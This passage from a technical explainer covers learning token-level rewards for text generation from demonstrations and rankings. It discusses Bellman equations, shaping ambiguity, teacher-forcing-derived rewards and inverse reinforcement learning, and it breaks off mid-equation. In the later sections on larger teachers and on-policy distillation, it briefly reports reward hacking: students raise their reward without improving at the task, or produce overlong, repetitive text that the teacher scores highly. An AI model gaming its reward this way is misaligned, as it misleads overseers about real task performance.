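# Learning token-level and partial-text rewards from demonstrations and rankings in text generation

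## Why unfinished text has no obvious reward

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. People mostly judge the text only once it is complete, for example by picking the better of two summaries or marking an answer right or wrong. Researchers who train or steer these models often need a finer signal, such as a reward for each token or for a half-written text. A reward is a number that scores behavior in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Some methods try to recover these finer rewards from demonstrations, which are texts that an expert or a stronger model wrote for the learner to imitate. Others try to recover them from rankings of finished outputs.

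With a good reward for unfinished text, training could change only the few words that spoiled an answer, and a system that writes several drafts at once could drop the weak ones early. But neither demonstrations nor rankings contain such a reward, and many different rewards fit either kind of data equally well.

### Writing as a series of choices

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, which has states, actions available in each state, a rule for which state comes next, and a reward for each step. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) applies this framework to text with an example in which the prompt "The color of the sky" is the first state. The model picks "is", and the state becomes "The color of the sky is". Then the model picks "blue".

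The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus every token written so far, and the action is the next token. Chan, Sun and colleagues point out in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) that the state has to be the whole prefix because the latest token alone carries too little of the history. The choice of token fixes the next state completely, since the token is simply added to the end of the prefix, whereas a robot that tries to step forward may slip. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the language model, which gives every possible next token a probability based on the prefix.

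Many reinforcement learning problems also have a discount factor, which makes later reward count for less. Work on language models usually leaves it out, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) and *Hista and Numca* (2026) do. Sun and van der Schaar point out that a correct answer of 300,000 tokens then counts as much as a correct answer of 300 tokens.

Unlike a game of Go, which has a winner, most writing has no built-in score. Sun and van der Schaar therefore treat text generation as a decision process with a missing reward, which has to be supplied from data.

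### Teacher forcing and exposure bias

One way round the missing reward is to do without it and copy good writing. Teacher forcing trains a model to predict each token of a reference text from the true tokens before it. With $x$ for the prompt and $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, training minimises

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a capable model further on demonstrations, normally uses this loss. The loss gives a signal at every token, much as a token reward would, but only for prefixes that the expert wrote.

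During training, the model always predicts the next word from correct preceding text. When it generates, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. One bad word can produce a prefix unlike any in the training data, which makes further mistakes more likely. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named this problem exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*.

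How much this matters for text is not settled. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) treats it as a basic limit of fine-tuning and cites theory in which the error bound grows faster than linearly. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) reports a measurement from a model that reads both images and text and was trained to match a larger one. On 1,000 held-out examples with responses of over 100 tokens, the paper sums the divergence between the two models, first along the reference text and then along the smaller model's own output. The gap between the two sums widened with length. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a small constant gap at each token would also make the running totals grow apart. In contrast, *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) cites experiments in which such errors hardly hurt text models, although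 its own audio model did considerably worse when it had to continue from its own tokens.

Teacher forcing also has a weakness with early tokens. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) recounts an argument by Bachmann and Nagarajan about tasks in which the first token takes planning and the later ones follow easily once part of the answer is visible. Teacher forcing always makes part of the answer visible, so the model learns the easy tokens by copying and gets too little training signal for the first. A loss at every token therefore does not guarantee enough training signal for the tokens that matter.

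The obvious way to fix exposure bias is to train the model on prefixes it wrote itself, but demonstrations don't provide a reward for continuing those prefixes. Ranzato and colleagues discuss an earlier method that sometimes feeds the model its own previous word but keeps the reference text as the target. Suppose the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so the method trains the model to write "walk" a second time. A demonstration gives the right next word only after the expert's prefix, so training on other prefixes requires some way to score text that no expert wrote.

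### A score that arrives at the end

Ranzato and colleagues scored the model's own output with automatic measures of its overlap with a reference text, BLEU and ROUGE. These measures apply to a complete output. Later work has often swapped them for a model of human preferences or a check on the final answer, but the timing is the same. Lee, Lee and Hwang (2023), in *Learning to Rank Generation with Pairwise Partial Rewards*, write the usual arrangement as

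$$R_t = \begin{cases} u(y; x) & \text{if } t \text{ is the last step,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $u(y; x)$ is the utility of the finished text $y$ for the prompt $x$. This is a sparse reward. A dense reward would put a number on every token.

Sparse rewards make it hard to work out which actions deserve the credit or blame for a result, which is called the credit assignment problem. Suppose a 200-token summary gets a low score because one figure is wrong. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, training multiplies the adjustment for every token by that one score, so the 199 harmless tokens get the same weight as the wrong figure. Over enough samples, the harmless tokens also appear in good summaries and the errors in credit average out, but getting enough samples is difficult because there are so many possible sentences. Ranzato and colleagues put the vocabulary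 at around 10,000 words or more and sentence length at 10 to 30 words, which gives at least $10^{40}$ possible sentences of 10 words.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) observe in *From r to Q* that the standard method learns its reward as if a whole response were one action, but then optimises the model token by token. This second stage does add a term at every token, but that term only discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage, and does not measure whether the token was a good one.

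### Reward, value and the Bellman equation

A token can earn nothing itself and still be an excellent choice because of what it leads to. Reinforcement learning keeps these two things apart. The reward $r(s,a)$ is what the model receives for adding token $a$ to prefix $s$. The value $V(s)$ is the total reward to be expected from prefix $s$ onward under a stated way of continuing. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for the token plus the value of the longer prefix $s'$ that results:

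$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s').$$

After the token that ends the text there is nothing more to collect, so the value there is zero.

The Bellman equation ties the value of a prefix to the values one token later. If the model always continues in the best possible way, the equation takes its hard form:

$$V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a).$$

The soft form replaces the maximum with a smooth version of it, called log-sum-exp:

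$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_a \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big).$$

The soft value describes a policy that receives the reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices spread out. This policy gives each next token the probability $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp(\beta(Q(s,a) - V(s)))$, so better tokens are more likely but none has probability zero. A larger $\beta$ makes the policy favour better tokens more sharply. With two possible tokens whose action values are 1 and 0, the hard value is 1. The soft value is about 1.31 at $\beta = 1$, where the bonus is large, and practically 1 at $\beta = 10$.

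The soft form suits language models because they already assign probabilities to possible next words. Under the hard form, a writer always chooses the best next word, or one of a few tied for best, which is not how people write.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

One could try to infer the reward that expert writers were pursuing from the good text they wrote. This approach is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) found that the problem has no unique answer, because a large set of reward functions makes the same observed behaviour optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, a reward of zero everywhere is always a possible solution, because every policy is optimal under it.

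Ng and Russell's remedy was a heuristic, to prefer rewards that separate the observed policy from its rivals as widely as possible. The more common remedy today is to assume that the expert follows the soft policy above. This helps a good deal, because the probabilities now show how much better one token is than another and not only which comes first. It does not finish the job. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that one can pick any value function $v$ at all and find a reward that produces both that value function and the observed policy. For text without a discount, their formula becomes

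$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - v(s').$$

With $k$ possible next tokens, there are $k$ unknown rewards at each prefix. The $k$ token probabilities must sum to one, so only $k-1$ of them are independent. This leaves one number, $v(s)$, undetermined at each prefix.

Cao and colleagues also show that the ambiguity can be resolved by observing experts who share a reward but act under different discounts, or in environments where actions have sufficiently different effects. For text, the first option would require writers with known and different discounts, which ordinary collections of demonstrations don't provide. The second seems unavailable, because adding a token has the same effect for every writer.

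The freedom that remains has a simple structure, known as potential-based shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the prefix, call it a potential, and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Summing these terms along a text cancels the intermediate potentials, leaving only the first and last. If finished texts have potential zero, the total reward of every response to a given prompt shifts by the same amount, $-\Phi(\text{prompt})$, so the best response stays the best. The same holds from any prefix onward, so the optimal policy does not change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved this for decision processes in general. They also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further knowledge of the process. Hao, Liu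 and Mou (2022), in *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation*, derive a reward from a model trained by teacher forcing and rely on the same cancellation.

A two-token text with a final score of 1 can have many different token rewards. The sparse reward is 0 for the first token and 1 for the second. Shaping with a potential of 0.7 after the first token changes these to 0.7 and 0.3, while a potential of −5 changes them to −5 and 6. All three rewards have the same total and the same optimal policy, yet the first token looks neutral in the first, good in the second and very bad in the third. A chart that colours each token by its reward can therefore be badly misleading unless the reader knows which potential was used. The sum $r(s,a) + V(s')$ is safer because shaping changes it by the same amount for every token that could follow $s$, so it still ranks those tokens correctly.

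### What rankings add

Rankings avoid the need for an expert writer, since people can often tell which of two texts is better without being able to write either. The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one text beats another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard loss for a preferred text $y_w$ and a rejected text $y_l$:

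$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

A text that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a text that scores 0.4 points higher has about a 60% chance. To learn token rewards, one replaces each text's score with the sum of its token rewards. But the loss then depends only on the two sums, so any way of dividing a sum among its tokens fits equally well.

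Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited data of each kind could reveal about the reward. They assume a discount, unlike most work on text, but the same pattern holds without one. Demonstrations from a soft policy determine the reward only up to shaping. Comparisons of complete sequences also determine it only up to shaping, but the potential must be the same at every starting point. Comparisons of fragments, of any length and starting anywhere, would determine the reward of every possible step. This last result is a strong reason to label unfinished text, but it assumes that judges compare fragments by the reward collected so far, with exactly Bradley–Terry noise. A person reading half an answer is probably also guessing how it will end. Hardly anyone collects such labels.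 One substitute is to assume rank preservation under truncation, meaning that if one finished text beats another, its prefix also beats the other's prefix of the same length.

Once there is a score for finished texts, the next step is to make the model write texts that score well without letting it drift too far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The standard objective is the expected score minus $1/\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. This problem has an exact solution:

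$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big).$$

The new policy gives each text a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times the exponential of $\beta$ times its reward. (Rafailov and colleagues use $\beta$ for the reciprocal, so their exponent is the reward divided by $\beta$.) If the reference model writes two texts equally often and their rewards are 1 and 0, the better text's share of the two rises from 50% to 73% at $\beta = 1$ and to over 99% at $\beta = 5$.

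The catch is $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities sum to one and runs over every text the model could write. Nobody can add that up. Going token by token avoids the giant sum but needs something else in its place. With a reward only at the end, the same solution gives each next token a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(\beta\, V(s')\big),$$

where $V$ follows the soft Bellman equation with each term in the sum weighted by the reference model's probability for that token. As $\beta$ grows, this value approaches the score of the best text still reachable from the prefix. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches the average score of the texts the reference model would go on to write. So even with a perfect judge of finished text, steering the model one token at a time takes a number for each unfinished one.

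### The example tree

A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a model can write only four outputs, each two tokens long, with A or B as the first token. The utility is the score a judge gives the finished output, and the chance is the reference model's probability of picking that second token given the first.

| First token | Finished output | Utility | Chance after the first token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
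| A | A1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| A | A2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | B1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B | B2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A judge can easily rank the finished outputs from best to worst as A1, B1, B2, A2, but has no score for A or B alone. The best and worst outputs both begin with A. Token rewards do not settle how good A or B is, because different token rewards can give the same totals. If the reward comes only at the end, both first tokens get 0. Adding a potential of 0.3 after B would give B a reward of 0.3 and leave 0.3 for the last token of B1 and 0.2 for the last token of B2, with every total unchanged.

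The model has the prompt in front of it and has written nothing yet. Which first token is better, A or B?

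## A reward read from a model trained by teacher forcing

One way to choose between A and B is to use a model trained on good writing. Such a model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. Hao and colleagues (2022) treated these logits as action values and inferred a reward for every token from them. Their method needs only the demonstrations used to train the model, not rankings. The model that supplies the logits is the teacher model, and the model then trained on the reward is the student.

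### Logits as action values

A language model turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function. With $f(s,a)$ for the logit of token $a$ after prefix $s$,

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp f(s,a')}.$$

Hao and colleagues assume that expert writers choose tokens by this formula, with the action value $q(s,a)$ in place of the logit. If one token's action value is 1 higher than another's, the writer is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it. The two formulas have the same form, so one can treat the logits as action values.

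Under this assumption, teacher forcing does the same thing as a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the action values that make the demonstrations most probable. The proof is short. The probability of a demonstration is the probability of its prompt, times the policy's probability for each token, times the probability that each token leads to the prefix that follows it. In text that last factor is always 1. For a dataset $D$ of prompts $x$ and responses $y$, the negative logarithm is therefore

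$$-\log P(D) = -\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \;-\; \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log \mu(x),$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the probability of the prompt. The model's parameters have no effect on $\mu$, so the second sum is a constant. The first sum is the teacher-forcing loss.

The proof of this theorem never uses a reward or a Bellman equation, so only the assumption connects the logits to rewards. The idea has also been used outside text generation. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a method by Klein and colleagues that uses a classifier's scores as action values. *Difference of Convex Functions Programming Applied to Control with Expert Data* (2016) recounts that Piot and colleagues used a more general fact in 2014, namely that for any function that scores actions in states, there is a reward that makes those scores the optimal action values.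 Such a reward exists even for a language model with random weights, so whether it has anything to do with good writing depends on the demonstrations and on how well the model learned from them.

The reward is unusually easy to compute for text because each token leads to exactly one next state, the longer prefix. In tasks where the next state is partly random, computing the reward requires knowing the probability of each possible next state and averaging over them.

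### From action values to rewards

Hao and colleagues rearrange the hard Bellman equation to get the reward:

$$r(s,a) = f(s,a) - \max_{a'} f(s', a'),$$

where $s'$ is the prefix after adding $a$. Nothing follows the last token, so its reward is simply its logit.

Suppose a teacher model has the following logits on the example tree.

| Output | Logit of first token | Logit of second token | First reward | Second reward | Total |
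| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| A2 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| B1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The reward for A is 2 − 3 = −1, and the reward for B is 1 − 1 = 0. B has the higher first reward, but A is the better choice under this teacher, because comparing the two tokens requires adding the value of the prefix that each leads to. The best total reward is then −1 + 3 = 2 starting with A and 0 + 1 = 1 starting with B, which are the original logits. A's reward is negative only because the largest logit after A is higher than the logit of A itself, so it doesn't mark A as a mistake.

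This calculation doesn't use the judge's utilities. This teacher would complete A as A1 about 95% of the time, whereas the reference model in the example tree does so 20% of the time. A teacher that had learned to copy the reference model would have a logit for A2 about 1.4 higher than for A1, so its reward would rank A2, the judge's worst output, above A1, the best. The method recovers what the demonstrators tended to write, so it is useful only if they tended to write well.

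The assumption also fits awkwardly with the Bellman equation. The assumption describes writers who choose tokens somewhat at random, but the maximum in the equation values each token as if the writer would continue perfectly from there. Both can hold only if writers ignore their own future mistakes at every step. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) works out a soft version for supervised fine-tuning, which avoids the mismatch by replacing the maximum with log-sum-exp.

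### Shifted logits and wrong logits

Adding the same number to every logit at a prefix leaves the probabilities unchanged, so teacher forcing cannot determine that number, although the rewards depend on it. Adding it changes the rewards by potential-based shaping, and Hao and colleagues use the usual cancellation to prove that this does not change the optimal policy. In the example, adding 5 to both logits after A changes the reward for A from −1 to −6 and the reward for the last token of A1 from 3 to 8, so the total stays at 2.

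The shifts leave the average update unchanged but can still make individual updates noisier. Hao and colleagues also divided the reward by 100 and clipped it to between −1 and 1, and a shift can push a reward past the clipping limit. If they divided first, clipping would affect only raw rewards larger than 100 in magnitude, so the effect of shifts on clipping may not have mattered much.

Another theorem deals with logits that are wrong in ways that do matter. Suppose there is a true reward $r^*$ with optimal action values $q^*$. Then for every prefix and token,

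$$|r(s,a) - r^*(s,a)| \le 2 \max_{s,a} |f(s,a) - q^*(s,a)|.$$

If no logit is off by more than 0.1, a token's reward is off by at most 0.2, because the token's own logit and the largest logit at the next prefix each add at most 0.1 to the error.

The bound is correct but of limited use. Errors can add up along a text. If every logit is off by at most 0.1, the total reward for a 20-token reply could still be off by 3.9. A more serious problem is that the maximum on the right-hand side covers every possible prefix, while teacher forcing trains the model only on prefixes that experts wrote. A student learning by trial and error will write many others. The student avoids exposure bias in its original form because it trains on its own text, but the teacher that scores this text learned only from expert text.

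### The text with the highest reward

Adding up the rewards along a whole response and rearranging gives

$$R(y) = \max_a f(s_1, a) - \sum_t \Big[ \max_a f(s_t, a) - f(s_t, y_t) \Big],$$

where $s_1$ is the prompt and $s_t$ is the prefix just before token $y_t$. The first term is the same for every response to the prompt. Each bracket is the gap between the largest logit and the logit of the token in the text, so it is never negative. In the example, the first term is 2. A1 has no gaps and keeps the full 2, B1 loses 1 on its first token, and A2 loses 3 on its second.

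The total is therefore highest when every token is the teacher's most probable one. A student that maximised this reward perfectly would write exactly what the teacher writes under greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable token at every step. The same is true if the student starts from a prefix that the teacher would not have written.

The formula also does not penalize length in itself. A text loses reward only where it departs from the teacher's top choice, so a long, repetitive passage can score almost as high as the best response if the teacher gives each repetition a high probability.

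### Training on prompts without references

Hao and colleagues used the reward for semi-supervised learning, where a developer has some demonstrations and a larger set of prompts without reference responses. They first trained T5-Base, a pretrained model with about 220 million parameters, on the demonstrations by teacher forcing. *LMReward* (2022), the code they released with the paper, uses this model as both the teacher and the starting point for the student. The student responds to the extra prompts, and the teacher's logits provide a reward for each token of those responses.

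The training algorithm is a variant of REINFORCE. In its basic form, REINFORCE samples a text from the student and adjusts the probability of each token in proportion to the total reward from that token to the end. Hao and colleagues made it off-policy, which means that the samples come from a different policy than the one in training. Here that policy, $\pi_b$, is a frozen copy of the student, and they replaced it with the current student every 5,000 updates. For each sampled text, the update follows

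$$\sum_t \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(y_t \mid s_t)}\, G_t\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t), \qquad G_t = \sum_{i \ge t} r(s_i, y_i).$$

The fraction corrects for token $y_t$ having come from the frozen copy, but not for the tokens after it, so $G_t$ still reflects how the frozen copy would continue the text. Between refreshes, the student therefore learns which tokens lead to high reward if the frozen copy finishes the text.

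The refresh period had a large effect. When the sampling policy was refreshed at every update, training became unstable, and most replies ended in "I'll have to think about it". With a refresh every 1,000 updates, the BLEU score on validation data rose quickly and then fell. With no refresh, it rose slowly and levelled off. Hao and colleagues attributed the failures to too little exploration, because once a phrase becomes likely, the samples contain few alternatives to it. That may well be right, but the score would also rise and then fall if the reward and BLEU gradually diverged. Hao and colleagues chose a refresh every 5,000 updates using the dialogue data and kept the same setting for paraphrasing.

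### Results in dialogue and paraphrasing

For dialogue, the demonstrations were about 60,000 pairs of messages and replies from the DailyDialog dataset. The extra prompts were a million lines of film dialogue from OpenSubtitles, without their replies. Hao and colleagues used cleaned versions of both datasets, because more than 20% of the original test examples also appeared in the training data. BLEU2 measures overlap with a reference reply in single words and word pairs, and BLEU4 also counts runs of three and four words. The duplicates had badly inflated earlier results. AdaLabel, an earlier dialogue system, scored 11.01 BLEU4 on the original data and 2.29 on the cleaned data.

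The paraphrasing experiments used 124,000 pairs of questions from Quora for training and another 510,000 sentences as extra prompts. The main measure was iBLEU, which is 0.9 times the BLEU4 score against the reference minus 0.1 times the overlap with the input. Copying the input unchanged scores 16.89 on this measure.

The experiments compared the method with self-training, in which the teacher writes responses to the extra prompts and the student imitates them. A second baseline used BLEU scores predicted by a separately trained model as the reward, with everything else unchanged. The experiments also tested versions of both rewards that gave the total only at the last token.

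| Training | Dialogue BLEU2 | Dialogue BLEU4 | Paraphrase iBLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher forcing only | 8.96 | 3.69 | 23.27 |
| Self-training | 9.10 | 3.73 | 23.44 |
| Learned BLEU reward, paid at the end | 9.45 | 3.73 | 23.27 |
| Learned BLEU reward, paid at each token | 10.34 | 4.18 | 23.27 |
| Teacher's reward, paid at the end | 9.75 | 3.99 | 23.63 |
| Teacher's reward, paid at each token | 11.02 | 4.30 | 23.78 |

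The teacher's reward did best on all three measures. In dialogue it raised BLEU2 by 23% and beat the reward trained to predict BLEU, which should have had an advantage on a BLEU test. Teacher forcing on the OpenSubtitles replies as well as DailyDialog gave only 8.75, so the extra prompts were more useful without their replies, probably because the subtitles are noisy. The method beat self-training even with 0.1% of the extra prompts, and cutting the demonstrations to a tenth lowered its score by 6.8%, compared with 10.6% for the learned BLEU reward.

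These scores are now mainly of historical interest. T5-Base is tiny by current standards, and a good reply to a casual remark may not share a single word with the reference. *Discovering Reward Functions for Language Models* (Hao, 2023), a master's thesis on the same work, concedes that BLEU is imperfect for dialogue because it ignores similarity of meaning. Hao and colleagues do not report variation between repeated runs or human ratings, even in their appendix, and neither appears in the thesis. The paraphrasing gain of 0.51 could easily be noise. The dialogue gain of 2.06 is harder to dismiss as noise, but it still needs an explanation.

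### Why the student might beat its teacher

The dialogue models all used greedy decoding, and the student began as a copy of the teacher, so its greedy replies had the highest possible reward before any reinforcement learning. A perfect optimiser would have left them unchanged, and BLEU2 would have stayed at 8.96. Barring clipping and exact ties, any new reply must have had a lower total reward than the one it replaced. The rise in BLEU2 to 11.02 therefore did not come from the student's greedy replies earning more reward.

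This argument applies less directly to paraphrasing, where the models used beam search with five candidates. Beam search keeps several partial texts at each step and can produce a different output from greedy decoding.

The extra prompts alone don't explain the improvement, because self-training used the same prompts and gained only 0.14. Hao and colleagues don't specify whether the teacher wrote its self-training responses by greedy decoding. If it did, self-training pushed the student directly towards the texts with the highest reward and still hardly helped, which makes the comparison even more informative.

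Spreading the reward over the tokens also seems to matter, since giving the same total reward at the end resulted in a score of 9.75. Hao and colleagues conclude that the token rewards assign credit in a meaningful way, but the mathematics supports a narrower reading. When the reward comes token by token, the update for each token leaves out the rewards of earlier tokens. Those rewards depend only on the prefix, so leaving them out reduces noise without changing the average update. The difference of 1.27 points must therefore come from less noisy training or from chance variation between runs, and repeated runs would be needed to tell which.

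One explanation that they did not test is that the student learned to avoid tokens that could lead to a serious mistake later. Such tokens are worth less during training because the texts come from random sampling. Suppose the logit of B in the example were 1.9 instead of 1. Greedy decoding would still choose A, whose logit is 2. But a policy that samples like the teacher would follow A with the bad second token about 5% of the time and lose 3 points when it did. This lowers the average total after A to about 1.86. After B, both second tokens are equally good, so the average stays at 1.9 and training pushes the student towards B. This could explain why the student's greedy replies moved away from the teacher's. It does not explain why BLEU went up, and the effect should fade as the student's choices become less random.

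Longer replies could also explain the higher BLEU score. BLEU has a brevity penalty, which in Hao's thesis multiplies the score by the ratio of output length to reference length whenever the output is shorter. In one example from the paper's appendix, both self-training and the learned BLEU reward produced "I see." in reply to a message about a shipment, while the new method produced "I see. I'll have to discuss it with my manager." If average length had grown from 80% to 98% of the reference length, with the same proportion of matching words, BLEU2 would have risen from 8.96 to about 10.98. These percentages are only an illustration, because Hao and colleagues do not report lengths, though they would have been easy to check.

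Pang and He (2021), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, suggest a more general reason why reinforcement learning might help. Teacher forcing encourages recall, because the model has to give some probability to everything people write, but evaluation requires every output to be good, which favors precision. Training that concentrates probability on the better texts could correct this mismatch. This explanation works well for models that sample at random but less well here, because greedy decoding already ignores everything but the most probable token at each step.

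Hao and colleagues also used BLEU on validation data to choose the refresh period, so it influenced training even though the reward itself does not use it. A mixture of longer replies and tuning seems a likely explanation for the gain, though the published results cannot rule out a real improvement in the replies.

### Larger teachers

The same group later used larger teachers. In *LLMR*, Li, Hao and Mou (2024) took the reward from T0-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that they prompted but did not fine-tune, and used it to train T5-Base. The student beat its teacher on all seven scores across two dialogue datasets and one news summary dataset. On DailyDialog, it scored 7.00 in BLEU2 and the teacher scored 5.57. However, a student that only imitated the teacher's outputs scored 6.19 there, so a student can beat a weak teacher without this reward. Li and colleagues suggest that imitation smoothed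 out the noise in the untuned teacher.

They also measured exposure bias directly, which the 2022 paper had not done. Their measure was the percentage by which the divergence between student and teacher was higher on the student's own text than on the teacher's. It stayed low at all lengths for the student trained on the reward, and was high for students trained to match the teacher's probabilities by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This supports training on the student's own text, but the percentage can also be low because the student diverges from the teacher on both kinds of text.

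With a stronger teacher, the advantage disappeared. *KETCHUP* (Fan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used another 3-billion-parameter teacher, already trained in summarisation and then fine-tuned for translation and school mathematics. None of the T5-Base students matched it. The teacher solved 40.71% of the mathematics problems and the best student 25.71%. A gap was to be expected, because the students were less than a tenth of the teacher's size, but the result is also consistent with a reward that is highest for the teacher's own text.

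To make training less noisy, Fan and colleagues also replaced the sum of $K$ consecutive rewards with the first token's logit minus the largest logit $K$ steps later. This is exact only if the student picks the teacher's top token at every step in between. Otherwise, it ignores the gaps between the top token's logit and the chosen token's logit at those steps. The students collected more reward than before and their task scores mostly improved, but the two did not always increase together. Fan and colleagues identify this as reward hacking, where a model gets a higher reward without doing the task correspondingly better, and they expect a more capable teacher to reduce it.

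More recent evidence suggests that capability alone may not be enough. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies a now common method in which the teacher scores each token of the student's own text by its log-probability. This reward differs from the one in the 2022 paper, but it relies just as heavily on the teacher's scores for text that the teacher did not write. With one teacher, the student's accuracy on AIME mathematics competition problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, just below the teacher's 39.3%. The gain came from making correct answers more likely. After extra sampling and manual checks, the trained student had solved no problem that the original student could not also solve given enough attempts.

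With another pair of models, 99.4% of the trained student's responses reached the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own responses reached the limit, and none were severely repetitive. Even before training, the teacher had given its highest scores to the student's overlong, repetitive responses. When Cui and colleagues kept the same teacher but trained the student only on responses that stayed under the limit, average accuracy rose by 3.08 percentage points.

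## Training on demonstrations with an inverse reinforcement learning objective

Teacher forcing leaves the overall level of the logits at each prefix undetermined, so any reward computed from them afterwards contains arbitrary shifts. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) changes the training loss to tie the logits at one prefix to the logits at the next. It adapts *IQ-Learn* (short for inverse soft-Q learning), a method from robot control and game playing that Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2021.

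### From a contest to a single function

Inverse reinforcement learning can take the form of a contest between a reward and a policy. Training looks for a reward that scores the expert's text above the model's, and for a policy that collects as much of that reward as possible. With $R(y)$ for the total reward of a response,

$$\max_r \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[R(y)] - \big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[R(y)] + H(\pi)\big) - \psi(r).$$

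Here $H(\pi)$ is the bonus for keeping choices spread out, and $\psi(r)$ is a regulariser that penalises extreme rewards. If the model writes text unlike the expert's, training can lower the reward for that text, and the policy then learns to produce less of it. The process reaches equilibrium when no permitted reward separates the model's text from the expert's any further.

Some methods train the model against a second network. The best known, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains this network to tell the expert's behaviour from the model's and turns its output into a reward for the model. GAIL needs fresh samples from the model throughout training and is often unstable.

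Garg and colleagues found a way to avoid the second network. For any fixed reward, the best policy is the softmax of the soft action values $Q$. Each $Q$ also corresponds to exactly one reward, which follows from rearranging the soft Bellman equation. With $\beta = 1$,

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s'), \qquad V(s') = \log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s',a').$$

(The reward in the previous section has the same form with a maximum in place of the log-sum-exp.) One function therefore supplies both the reward and the best policy for it. The most that any policy can collect from prompt $x$, counting reward and bonus together, is $V(x)$. The contest becomes a search for a single $Q$:

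$$\max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, y_t) - V(x)\Big] - \psi(r).$$

Along a demonstration, the values of successive prefixes cancel, which leaves

$$\sum_t r(s_t, y_t) = V(x) + \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t).$$

The expression in square brackets is therefore just the log-probability of the demonstration, and without the regulariser the whole method reduces to teacher forcing. (*Beyond Imitation* uses this to argue that plain supervised fine-tuning is already a special case of IQ-Learn.)

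*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that the other terms in the objective leave the usual shifts undetermined, so the regulariser has to determine them. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, describes inverse reinforcement learning as supervised fine-tuning with the extra constraint that the policy must be optimal for some reward. With no limits on the reward, any softmax policy meets this constraint.

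Garg and colleagues show that each regulariser corresponds to a different measure of distance between the expert's behaviour and the model's. For example, limiting the size of the reward gives total variation distance, and penalising the squared reward gives the $\chi^2$-divergence. Wulfmeier and colleagues chose the squared penalty for text. Under this penalty, the best reward for a step is proportional to $1 - \rho/\rho_E$, where $\rho$ and $\rho_E$ are how often the model and the expert take that step. The reward is zero when the model takes a step as often as the expert does, so it measures how the model still differs from its examples rather than how good the writing is.

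### Maximum likelihood plus a penalty

Wulfmeier and colleagues rewrite the objective in terms of the model's own logits $f$. Without a discount, the loss for one demonstration is

$$L = \sum_t \Big[ -\log \pi(y_t \mid s_t) + \lambda \big( f(s_t, y_t) - V(s_{t+1}) \big)^2 \Big],$$

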